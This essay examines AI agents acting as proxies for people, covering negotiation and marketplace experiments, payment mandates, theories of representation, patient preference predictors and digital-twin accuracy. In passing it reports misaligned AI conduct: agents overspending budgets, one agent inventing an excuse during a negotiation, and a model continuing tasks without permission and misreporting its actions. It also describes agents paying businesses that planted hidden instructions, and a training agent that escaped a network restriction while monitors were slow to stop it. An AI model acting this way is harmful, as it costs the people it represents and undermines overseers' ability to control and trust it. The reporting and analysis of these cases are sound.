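Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent received an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had to get the lowest price it could. It had one of five budgets, ranging from 20 per cent below the wholesale cost to 20 per cent above the retail price. After each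 exchange, another model extracted the latest price and judged whether the two sides had agreed. Talks could last up to 30 rounds.

Stronger models generally won better terms. Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as weak ones, and compared the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Weak buyers paid about 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 did when facing a strong seller, and weak sellers took in about 7 to 14 per cent less than it did when facing a strong buyer. The average payment was around $1.4 million, so property must dominate these figures, and they may not hold for cheaper goods such as wheelchairs. The models are also old by now. But within the Qwen family too, larger models got better deals than smaller ones.

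When the budget exceeded the retail price, several buyers' agents lost money by revealing it early. The seller's agent then raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer's agent paid more than the listed price. This resembles the case of the agent that valued Irene's wheelchair at 150, except that here the seller's agent deliberately exploited the high figure. Generous budgets also made agents settle sooner, and average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points across the five budgets.

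Agents sometimes exceeded the budget, and the better bargainers were not always better at staying within it. Qwen2.5-7B overspent in about 12 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6 per cent. OpenAI's o3, which got the best prices overall, overspent in 2.7 per cent, compared with only 0.4 per cent for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

Shopping also involves choosing whom to buy from. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items to the customer, and any other order was worth nothing. The researchers subtracted the price paid from the order's value and added up the results across customers.

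When the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Lengthening the list of search results from three to a hundred also cut the total gain, by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most of these agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they had found. These results cast some doubt on the claim by Shahidi and colleagues that agents can search exhaustively where humans must sample.

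The agents also accepted the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, so a business could gain more by answering quickly than by charging less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions, although it almost completely resisted fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions in the businesses' descriptions. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to a business that planted such instructions.

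Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people instead of the invented customers in both of these studies. For a week, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Everyone had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, the office messaging system, without consulting anyone.

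Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus versions led to real exchanges. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Opus, the stronger model, also did better here. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

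In a small survey, people represented by Haiku agents mostly didn't seem to notice that they had got worse deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance could easily produce that split, but so could a modest real preference, so it doesn't prove that people couldn't tell the difference. Participants also saw their results from all four markets before ranking them, which ordinary customers can't do. A customer who sells a bicycle for $38 has little reason to complain if they never learn about the $65 price.

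This weakens Krier's reassurance that competition will make agents loyal because customers will identify and abandon the bad ones. Customers who can't recognise a poor deal won't know when to switch. In Project Deal, asking for tougher tactics also didn't make up for having a weaker model. Participants who asked for them didn't pay less, and their higher selling prices came almost entirely from higher asking prices. Anthropic acknowledges that this result is in tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's instructions affect how well their agents perform.

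The participants had volunteered and worked for the company that made the agents, so their general satisfaction is weak evidence that other people would be satisfied. Two incidents are at least as informative. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, because it had modelled his taste very well but not his needs. Another agent invented an excuse for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving house, and anything a proxy makes up in a negotiation is said on behalf of the person it represents.

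### Limits on authority

The simplest way to limit an agent is to put the limit in its prompt, but the overspending that Zhu and colleagues found shows that this can fail. A limit in the payment system is safer because it doesn't depend on the model following its instructions. Bansal and colleagues mention one design, Google's Agent Payment Protocol, which uses cryptographically signed "mandates" to handle payments that agents start. Google developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal.

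A signed mandate can work like a narrow power of attorney. Irene might use her private key to sign a statement that her agent may buy one used folding wheelchair for up to 100 euros by Friday. The payment provider checks the signature and the terms before it releases any money. Nobody can change the terms without invalidating the signature, so the mandate also serves as evidence if she later disputes the purchase.

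The 100-euro spending cap would have blocked the purchase at 105 euros but not the one at 90. It limits how much Irene can lose on each purchase, but it doesn't make her agent better at bargaining. She also needs a cap on total spending, or the agent could make many small purchases that are each under the limit. It would be better for the mandate to show the 100-euro figure only to the payment provider, because a seller who sees it knows how much she is willing to pay.

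Revocation cancels the authority before it expires. It can't undo a completed purchase, and it works only if whoever relies on the mandate checks that it is still valid. If Irene withdraws it at ten o'clock and the seller, relying on an old copy, accepts her agent's offer a minute later, she and the seller have a dispute. Short expiry dates reduce this risk, but they require her to sign more often. For high-stakes transactions, Bansal and colleagues favour keeping people involved in the decision.

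If an agent exceeds its authority, the loss could fall on the person who delegated the decision or on the firm that built or deployed the agent. Shahidi and colleagues say it is still contested who should bear it. A 2024 European Union directive already extends product liability to software and its updates, so Anthropic slightly overstates the gap when it says that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf don't exist yet. But the directive may not help someone whose agent merely paid too much, because a bad bargain is not quite the same as a defective product.

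### Staying within scope in late 2026

Mandates can restrain payments, but agents also use browsers, passwords and email, where much more depends on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little supervision, in October 2026, but shelved the release after internal tests, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, or failed to tell users accurately what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model.

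The same model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up when a task becomes hard. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. For example, if the wheelchair Irene's agent was sent to buy has gone, a persistent agent might look on another site, and it might also open an account there in her name. She would welcome the search but might not want the account.

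Inaccurate reports are arguably a worse fault in a proxy than overstepping. Irene can correct an agent that oversteps if she finds out. But if she can't trust its reports, she needs a record it didn't write, such as a bank statement or the seller's receipt, and many of the things agents do leave neither.

The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release in early September, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulation. These cybersecurity tests don't measure how often a shopping agent would exceed its instructions. But like o3's budget violations, they suggest that a more capable model won't necessarily be better at keeping to its limits.

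On 20 September an agent in training at OpenAI (not GPT-6.1 Astra), which was supposed to work offline, got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. A similar delay in revoking a shopping agent's authority could let it make many purchases in the meantime.

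## What it means to represent a person faithfully

An agent that spends more than its principal allowed has failed on any view. Many other mistakes are harder to classify, because nobody can call a vote or a statement wrong without some idea of what it should have matched. People who want a faithful proxy may want at least four different things:

- Behaviour: the proxy does what its principal would have done.
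- Outcome: the proxy brings about the result that the principal's own participation would have produced.
- Informed preference: the proxy chooses what the principal would choose if better informed.
- Interests: the proxy does what is best for the principal.

The four standards often coincide. If Irene would vote for the night bus, would still want it after reading the plans, and would benefit from it, a proxy that votes for it meets all four.

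### A case in which all four disagree

Suppose a city asks five residents, including Irene, how many hours a day to close the old town to cars, and adopts their average answer. The other four say 10. Irene would say 5, so she could still drive her mother to the clinic, and the average would be 9. But she is at work, so her proxy answers for her, and the city gives proxies' answers half weight because it doesn't fully trust them.

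If the proxy answers 5, as Irene would have, the closure lasts about 9.4 hours, because the proxy's answer gets less weight than hers would have. To get the 9 hours Irene would have got in person, the proxy has to exaggerate and answer 1.

Irene still hasn't read the annex with the badge exemption. If she had, she would say 8 hours, because her only remaining worry would be a friend whose shop in the old town needs deliveries. Irene has weak lungs, and 12 hours would be best for her health. She knows this and would still put her friend first, so more information wouldn't change her answer to 12.

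| Standard | Proxy's answer | Resulting closure | What someone needs to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 5 hours | 9.4 hours | Irene's own answer |
| Outcome | 1 hour | 9 hours | The result if she had taken part |
| Informed preference | 8 hours | 9.8 hours | Her answer after reading the annex |
| Interests | 12 hours | 10.2 hours | A theory of what is good for her |

The behaviour and outcome standards require different answers here only because the city gives proxies half weight. If it counted them fully, an answer of 5 would meet both standards. The rule is invented, but a similar discount probably applies wherever people take a machine's words less seriously than a neighbour's.

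To match the outcome, the proxy must also know or guess what everyone else will say. If the others had said 6, it would have to answer 4.2 rather than 1. And answering 1 misrepresents Irene as having an extreme opinion, which she might mind more than an extra half-hour of closure.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued over a similar choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes delegates as representatives who follow their constituents' expressed preferences, and trustees as those who follow their own understanding of the best action. It associates the delegate view with James Madison and the trustee view with Edmund Burke. Burke said of a representative's judgement, in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, that the representative "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

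A proxy that meets the behaviour standard is a delegate, and one that pursues Irene's interests whatever she thinks of them is closer to a trustee. The informed-preference standard falls in between, because the goals come from Irene while the proxy supplies the facts. The outcome standard doesn't fit well anywhere on the scale from delegate to trustee. Like the delegate view, it takes its target from Irene's own conduct, but it allows the proxy to say things she never would.

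Burke's trustee doesn't quite serve the voter's interests either, because Burke wanted members of Parliament to pursue the good of the whole nation. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1967) notes in *The Concept of Representation* that he also saw interests as belonging to trades and places rather than to individuals. Birmingham elected no members, but he considered it represented because Bristol's members spoke for the same trading interest. By that reasoning, one proxy could represent every bus driver in the city. A twin built only from Irene's demographic details comes uncomfortably close to being that kind of proxy.

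Pitkin calls the dispute between the two views the mandate-independence controversy, and she doesn't think imitating the principal settles it, even when there is only one. Her example is Jones, who is bad with figures and sends someone to a financial conference in his place. Jones would panic at the figures and probably choose badly, but his representative surely has no duty to do the same.

In her own account, the representative must act in the principal's interest, but the principal is capable of judgement, has wishes that still matter, and doesn't object to what the representative does. The two may disagree at times, though not seriously and persistently. This suggests testing proxies by showing people what their proxies did and counting the objections. Irene would probably accept an answer of 8 once she had seen the annex, and might well object to 12. The test only works if she looks,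 because we can't infer anything from her silence if she never opened the report.

In a 2009 criticism summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Rehfeld argued that the traditional distinction between delegates and trustees runs three questions together: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement the representative relies on, and how far the representative responds to sanctions. Separating them helps in designing software, where each can be its own setting. Irene's proxy could aim only at her good, rely on its own reading of the annex, and still give way whenever she corrects it. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies the distinction to language models and argues that designers increasingly have to address the tension between the two roles as AI systems make decisions on people's behalf.

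### What "better informed" includes

In their proposal for shareholder voting, Fulay and colleagues treat accuracy and the quality of preferences as separate goals. A system can record exactly what investors want even if those investors know almost nothing about what they are voting on. Fulay and colleagues connect the quality of preferences to "extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of an AI system that follows the choices people would make if they were more informed, more rational or more experienced.

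Those are three quite different changes. Giving Irene the annex makes her more informed. A more rational Irene might stop putting off thoughts about her lungs, and a more experienced one might have lived with the closure for a year and found that she liked the quiet. Adding information changes her the least, and it is the only change that researchers can test quickly. They could brief a random group of principals, ask them again, and compare their new answers with their proxies' predictions. To predict what a more rational Irene would want, somebody has to decide which of her present habits of thought are mistakes, and a proxy that relies on such judgments is acting much more like a trustee.

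Even the modest version leaves open how people become informed. Fulay and colleagues note that an investor who studies a proposal alone may reach a different decision from one who discusses it with other shareholders. Irene might say 8 after reading the annex at home and 9 after hearing from the neighbour with asthma. Both answers are better informed, and the standard gives no basis for choosing between them. Whoever decides what people read or whom they talk to therefore has some power over the vote.

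### Copying a person or reproducing the outcome

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, expressed the outcome standard mathematically in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025). They had presented the work at a workshop in 2023.

The account starts with a group of participants and a set of possible outcomes. Each participant has preferences over the outcomes and a behaviour, *π*, which gives the probability of each possible remark or vote in each situation. It uses probabilities because the same person may phrase the same complaint differently on different days.

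A mechanism, *τ*, takes the current situation and everything the participants have just said or done, and produces the next situation. It could be a voting rule, a chairperson or a piece of software. After a fixed number of steps the process stops, and the final situation is the outcome, *ω*. The participants' behaviour and the mechanism together determine how likely each outcome is. Each participant has a payoff function, which assigns every outcome a number for how good it is for that person.

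Suppose a proxy with behaviour *π′* takes Irene's place. One could require *π′* to equal *π* in every situation, which would make the proxy a clone. Training a model to imitate recorded behaviour is called behavioural cloning. Jarrett and colleagues use it to train proxies, but argue that an exact match is both too strict and too weak a standard for judging them.

Requiring a proxy to say exactly what the person would say is too strict, because much of what people say doesn't affect the outcome. Irene might demand the badge exemption in an annoyed message with two spelling mistakes, while her proxy asks for it politely. If the mechanism responds only to the request, the result will be the same. In principle, one could require a match only on the relevant part of each message, but Jarrett and colleagues concede that it is seldom clear which part that is.

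Comparing replies one at a time is too weak a test because small errors can grow as the process continues. If the proxy's opening statement leaves out the clinic, the first draft of an agreement may leave it out too, and the proxy then has to react to a draft that Irene would never have faced. A perfect clone would make no such errors, but people can build only approximate copies.

Jarrett and colleagues therefore compare expected payoffs at the end of the whole process. A proxy is equivalent to Irene if the participants can expect the same payoffs whichever of the two takes part, for every mechanism and payoff function under consideration. They prove that every exact clone passes this test. Some proxies that aren't clones also pass if part of what people say never affects the payoffs. An intermediate test would require the proxy to have the same effect at each step, but only exact clones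 can pass it if every conceivable mechanism is under consideration.

Real proxies will rarely match exactly, so the next step is to measure the gap. Let *V*(*π*, *τ*, *Q*) stand for the expected payoffs when people behave according to *π* under mechanism *τ*, and payoff function *Q* assigns the numbers. Then:

Representativity(*π*, *π′*) = the maximum, over all *τ* and *Q*, of *L*(*V*(*π*, *τ*, *Q*), *V*(*π′*, *τ*, *Q*))

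Here *L* is any measure of the discrepancy between the two sets of payoffs. Lower scores are better and zero is perfect, although the name "representativity" suggests that higher is better.

Suppose, for example, that Irene's payoff is 10 if the closure includes the exemption and 0 if it doesn't. In a discussion, she would win the exemption six times out of ten and her proxy five times out of ten, so their expected payoffs are 6 and 5. In a ballot, she and her proxy would each win it four times out of ten, so both expected payoffs are 4. The gaps are 1 and 0, and the score is the larger gap, 1. Adding another mechanism can raise the score but never lower it.

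The range of payoff functions also matters, because equal average payoffs can hide different outcomes. Suppose Irene would always secure a compromise worth 5 to her, while her proxy wins 10 half the time and nothing the other half. Their expected payoffs are equal, but anyone who dreads getting nothing would much prefer to go in person. Adding a payoff function that rewards only the compromise would show the difference.

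### The experiment with written critiques

To test whether models could do this, Jarrett and colleagues used records from the research behind the Habermas Machine, a mediator that helps groups find consensus. In these records, 2,290 people in the United Kingdom took part in 1,662 discussions of divisive political questions, in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion, the mediator drafted a consensus statement, each participant critiqued the draft in writing, and the mediator revised it. The participants never saw one another's texts.

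The proxies replaced people only at the critique step. Each received the question, the draft, and the opinion that the person it represented had already written on that question, along with that person's opinions and critiques from other discussions. This is much easier than representing someone who has said nothing about the subject. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned shared models of 1 billion and 30 billion parameters on 1,332 of the discussions and tested them on the other 330, which involved different people and questions.

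One participant agreed with a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model produced a response with the same view and the same worry. Without fine-tuning, the same model produced a response that doubted whether the tax should exist at all. The fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model produced only a generic comment that the draft captured the issue well.

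The researchers then had the mediator revise its draft using the proxies' critiques instead of the real ones. Critiques from untrained proxies led to final statements with significantly lower estimated payoffs for the people they replaced. Fine-tuned proxies caused little or no loss, even when they replaced the whole group. Among fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models, those given demographic details instead of their principals' past opinions and critiques predicted the real critiques much less well.

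Another 1-billion-parameter model produced these payoffs by estimating how strongly each participant would agree with each statement; nobody asked the participants. If the estimates didn't account for someone's unusual worry, they wouldn't fall when the final statement left it out, so "little or no loss" may partly reflect what the model couldn't detect. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the most solid basis for any claim to represent someone, and call for checks with real people.

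The models are also old. The proxies, the mediator and the payoff model all belonged to the Chinchilla family, which dates from 2022. The model that compared the texts was Google's PaLM 2, from 2023. Current models would probably write better critiques, perhaps without any fine-tuning, but the experiment can't show whether they would match the individual more closely.

### Passing the test without any influence

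The outcome standard has a more basic weakness that better models wouldn't remove. In a referendum that Irene's side loses by 2,000 votes, her proxy can vote either way without changing the result. If her vote would decide one referendum in 10,000, a proxy that always voted against her wishes would still reproduce the right outcome 99.99 per cent of the time, even though every vote it cast would be wrong by the behaviour standard.

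Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment. When a proxy replaced one randomly chosen participant, PaLM 2 rated the resulting statements about equally similar to the originals, whichever proxy wrote the critique. Even the smallest untrained model fell only 13 per cent short of the best possible score. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the mediator, which tended to disregard critiques that disagreed with the others. When proxies replaced the whole group, the gap grew to 30 per cent.

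A single participant still had some influence, though, because replacing even one person with an untrained proxy lowered the estimated payoff. The two measures may differ because the payoff model scored the statement from that person's point of view, while PaLM 2 compared whole statements, in which one lost objection is a small change.

This weakness poses the greatest risk to people with unusual opinions. A mediator that discounts outliers is most likely to ignore them, so their proxies can make the largest errors without affecting the result. If a panel ignored Irene in person, a proxy that it also ignored would count as a faithful replacement for her. A base model's defaults are also most likely to misrepresent people with unusual opinions.

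The formal definition partly solves this problem, because a proxy's score depends on its worst case among the mechanisms considered. If one of these lets Irene alone decide, a proxy that votes against her wishes will score badly. But the experiment used a single mediator, and a city might reasonably object to judging proxies by a procedure it will never use. A more realistic test would be to replace everyone who shares a minority view with proxies at the same time, since together they may have enough influence for the proxies' errors to matter.

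Using Irene's own participation as the target is also awkward if she is a poor speaker and her proxy is a good one. The proxy may win an exemption that she would have failed to get. It would then have missed the target, although she would presumably be delighted.

Reproducing outcomes is a sensible aim for a researcher who wants to know how a new voting rule or mediator would perform. Jarrett and colleagues say their training is meant for such simulations, not for replacing human accountability. But a proxy that votes in Irene's name should be judged first by whether it votes as she would, because she has a claim to have her view counted correctly even when it loses. Whether it reproduces the outcome is a further check.

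### Deciding for patients who have lost capacity

Medicine has faced these questions for decades, with far more at stake. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the treatment to continue.

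Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate who decides for a patient should make the decision the patient would have made if she were able to. The main alternative is to choose whatever best promotes her well-being. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that this should settle the matter. A perfect prediction would answer only the factual question.

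When someone makes a single decision for a single patient, that choice determines the outcome, so a wrong choice can't pass as faithful on the grounds that it made no difference. But "what S would have decided" could still mean the answer she would have given the day before she collapsed, when she may have known very little about vegetative states, or the answer she would give after a careful explanation from a doctor. The law's wording doesn't clearly specify whether her behaviour or her informed preference should count.

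Researchers usually test surrogates by describing hypothetical illnesses to patients, asking which treatments they would want, and separately asking a relative or other chosen surrogate to predict the answers. A systematic review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* adds that accuracy in the review was 79 per cent for questions about the patient's current health but 58 per cent for scenarios involving dementia.

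A high rate of agreement can also hide a failure to recognise patients with unusual preferences. A separate study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 patient-surrogate pairs about hypothetical strokes. Surrogates agreed with patients about a clot-dissolving drug 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

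Some surrogates may not be trying to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, five of whom said they wouldn't use software to predict the patient's wishes because they decided by the patient's best interests. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates paid more attention to well-being than to preferences. It also cites a review that found relatives predicted better when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment. Some of surrogates' apparent inaccuracy may therefore come from applying a different standard.

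Preferences still matter when a decision follows the patient's best interests. As *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* observes, there is often no medically superior option, and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. A doctor can estimate S's chance of recovery but can't calculate how much a small chance would have been worth to her.

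### A rule for everyone or a model of one patient

A simple rule that uses no information about the individual can predict patients' treatment preferences about as well as the relatives who act as their surrogates. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule which assumes that patients want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise that they don't. Across scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 per cent. These scenarios were easier than those in the full review, which is probably why the surrogates did better than the 68 per cent found there.

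This rule is as accurate as a husband, but accuracy isn't all that matters, because the rule gives the same answer for everyone in S's condition. In one survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that follows the majority is right about three-quarters of these people and wrong about the rest, and it offers no way to tell which group S belongs to.

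Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this approach into the Patient Preference Predictor, a statistical model that would also use characteristics such as age, sex and religion. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* dates their formal proposal to 2014. Critics objected that even a correct prediction doesn't respect a patient's own values if it comes from other people's data.

Earp and colleagues responded with a personalised version, the P4, a language model that would be fine-tuned on material from the patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records, and answers to questions about treatment. Developers could give medical material more weight than, say, a shopping history by showing it to the model more often during training. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient wanted, how strongly and with how much certainty, and how the patient wanted others to make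 the decision. It is in effect a digital twin of a patient who can no longer correct it. When Earp and colleagues proposed the P4, nobody had built or tested one, and their case rested largely on successes in predicting other preferences, such as film ratings.

Some critics of the earlier predictor argue that a decision should rest only on reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have considered, and that a machine can't appreciate these. Earp and colleagues reply that people don't demand this of relatives. If S's husband correctly reports what she told him last month, few would object that he never understood her reasons. This reply is good for a P4 trained on S's own answers to medical questions. It is weaker for one that infers her wishes from old emails, because her husband is reporting a decision she expressed, whereas the model's output is a guess based on something else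 she said.

Patients may also care about the method. Someone might accept a prediction based on medical records but hate the idea of one based on social media posts, even if the second were more accurate. Earp and colleagues would let people restrict the sources or refuse a P4 altogether, though this only helps those who think about it before they fall ill. Many people's wishes about method may be less firm than they seem. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to family involvement once they learned that relatives often don't know what patients want.

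Researchers still disagree about the design. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* proposes a different AI-based predictor, while *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* suggests digital tools that would let people choose for themselves instead of having their preferences inferred.

No P4 design removes the problem of checking whether its predictions are right. Researchers can compare a P4's predictions with answers that patients gave to hypothetical questions while they were well, but people don't always choose in a real illness as they did on a questionnaire. Earp and colleagues want a P4 to report its uncertainty, which would help. But if it predicted that S would want to continue treatment, her husband and parents could argue about the evidence, and she could never tell them who was right. Researchers can test voters' twins much more directly, because Irene can come home from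 work and say how she would have voted.

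## How accurately digital twins predict individual people

Researchers can test Irene's twin by asking it and Irene the same questions and comparing their answers. Several teams have done this with thousands of real people, and their results seem to conflict. One well-known study reported that twins predicted people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced them when asked again. Another found twins hardly more accurate than a model with no information about the person. Much of the difference comes from how each team calculated its score and what it compared the score with.

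### How to score a twin

When a question has separate options, accuracy is usually the share of questions on which the twin picks the same option as the person. On a numerical scale, researchers often give partial credit for near misses:

Accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

If Irene answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Guesses can also score high under this formula. If people's answers spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 100, random numbers score about 0.67 on average, and answering 50 every time scores 0.75. A twin with an accuracy of 0.75 may therefore be poor at predicting an individual's answers.

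People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so it seems unfair to expect a twin to match them perfectly. Normalised accuracy allows for this by dividing the twin's accuracy by the person's test-retest consistency, the share of answers they repeat when asked again. If a twin matches 72 per cent of Irene's answers, and she repeats 80 per cent of them two weeks later, its normalised accuracy is 90 per cent. But the division also raises the scores of poor predictors, so a crude rule that matches 60 per cent of her answers gets 75 per cent.

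A twin can also match Irene more often than she matches herself. If she says yes to a question on eight days out of ten, her answers on two different days will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A twin that always says yes will match her 80 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 118 per cent (80 ÷ 68).

A high score on either measure is also compatible with a twin that can't tell people apart. Suppose Irene and two neighbours rate three proposals from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and all three of their twins give the same ratings:

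| Proposal | Irene | Omar | Lena | Each of the three twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night bus | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Swimming pool | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Closing the old town to cars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Every twin's prediction is within one point of the person's actual answer, and the average accuracy is 0.89. But the predictions reflect only that the night bus is popular and the closure isn't.

Researchers can detect this by calculating correlation across people rather than across questions. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no such relationship. Across questions, it shows whether a twin gives higher ratings to the proposals its own principal likes more, and here it is at least 0.96 for all three people. Across people, it shows whether the twins of a proposal's keener supporters rate it higher than the other twins do. Here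 all three twins give each proposal the same rating as one another, so this correlation is undefined, though researchers may record it as zero.

### Interviews, surveys and the 85 per cent figure

The 85 per cent figure comes from the 2024 version of the study by Park and colleagues, in which twins based on two-hour interviews predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes to subjects such as politics, religion and family. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the figure is normalised, not a raw rate of agreement. Twins given only demographic information reached about 70 per cent.

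In the current version, Park and colleagues used the same people's answers but ran the twins on Claude Opus 5.5. They scored 150 questions by exact match, so an answer in the middle of a scale counted as correct only if the person had also chosen it. The right-hand column below shows each result divided by the participants' own consistency.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Share of participants' own consistency |
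|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and surveys | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Twins given a person's age, sex, race and politics were only about one percentage point more accurate than a rule that gave everyone the most popular answer. Twins given the interview closed half of the gap between that rule's accuracy and the participants' own consistency, and twins given both the interview and the surveys closed two-thirds of it. I think this is the best evidence so far that a twin can capture something about an individual.

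A further test with 200 participants supports this. Park and colleagues compared each twin with the person and with a generic simulation that had no personal information. The demographic twins agreed with the generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the person 61 per cent. Twins built from interviews and surveys agreed more often with the person (73 per cent) than with the generic simulation (64 per cent).

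Shorter interviews may be enough. When the researchers randomly deleted 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points. That is encouraging for a voting system that has to recruit busy people, although a random fifth of a two-hour interview presumably touches on many more topics than a 24-minute interview would.

The participants also played five economic games with real payments, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. The twins were about as accurate as predicting the sample's average choice for everyone, which would have given an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twins given demographics had an average error of 0.27, and those given interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29. Fine-tuned models reduced the error to about 0.24, but did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer, like the twins in the invented table.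 An agent that bargains for Irene has to predict choices like these, and a long interview about her life may not help it much.

Three of the study's authors founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns a share in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. Their code is public and other academics can apply for the survey answers, but the interviews remain private, so outsiders can't fully repeat the work.

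The second favourable result comes from *Twin-2K-500*, an open dataset. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 US adults in four waves, for about two and a half hours per person. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. They withheld 88 other questions from the twins, mostly from classic experiments on errors of judgement and from a study of what people would buy. Participants answered these 88 questions twice, at least two weeks apart.

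Twins running on GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.7 per cent, with partial credit for near misses, while the participants' own consistency was 81.7 per cent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 88 per cent. But random answers scored 59.2 per cent, which would be 72 per cent after the same division. The twins closed a little over half of the gap between random guessing and the participants' own consistency. Changing the format, summarising the answers or fine-tuning the model made no great difference.

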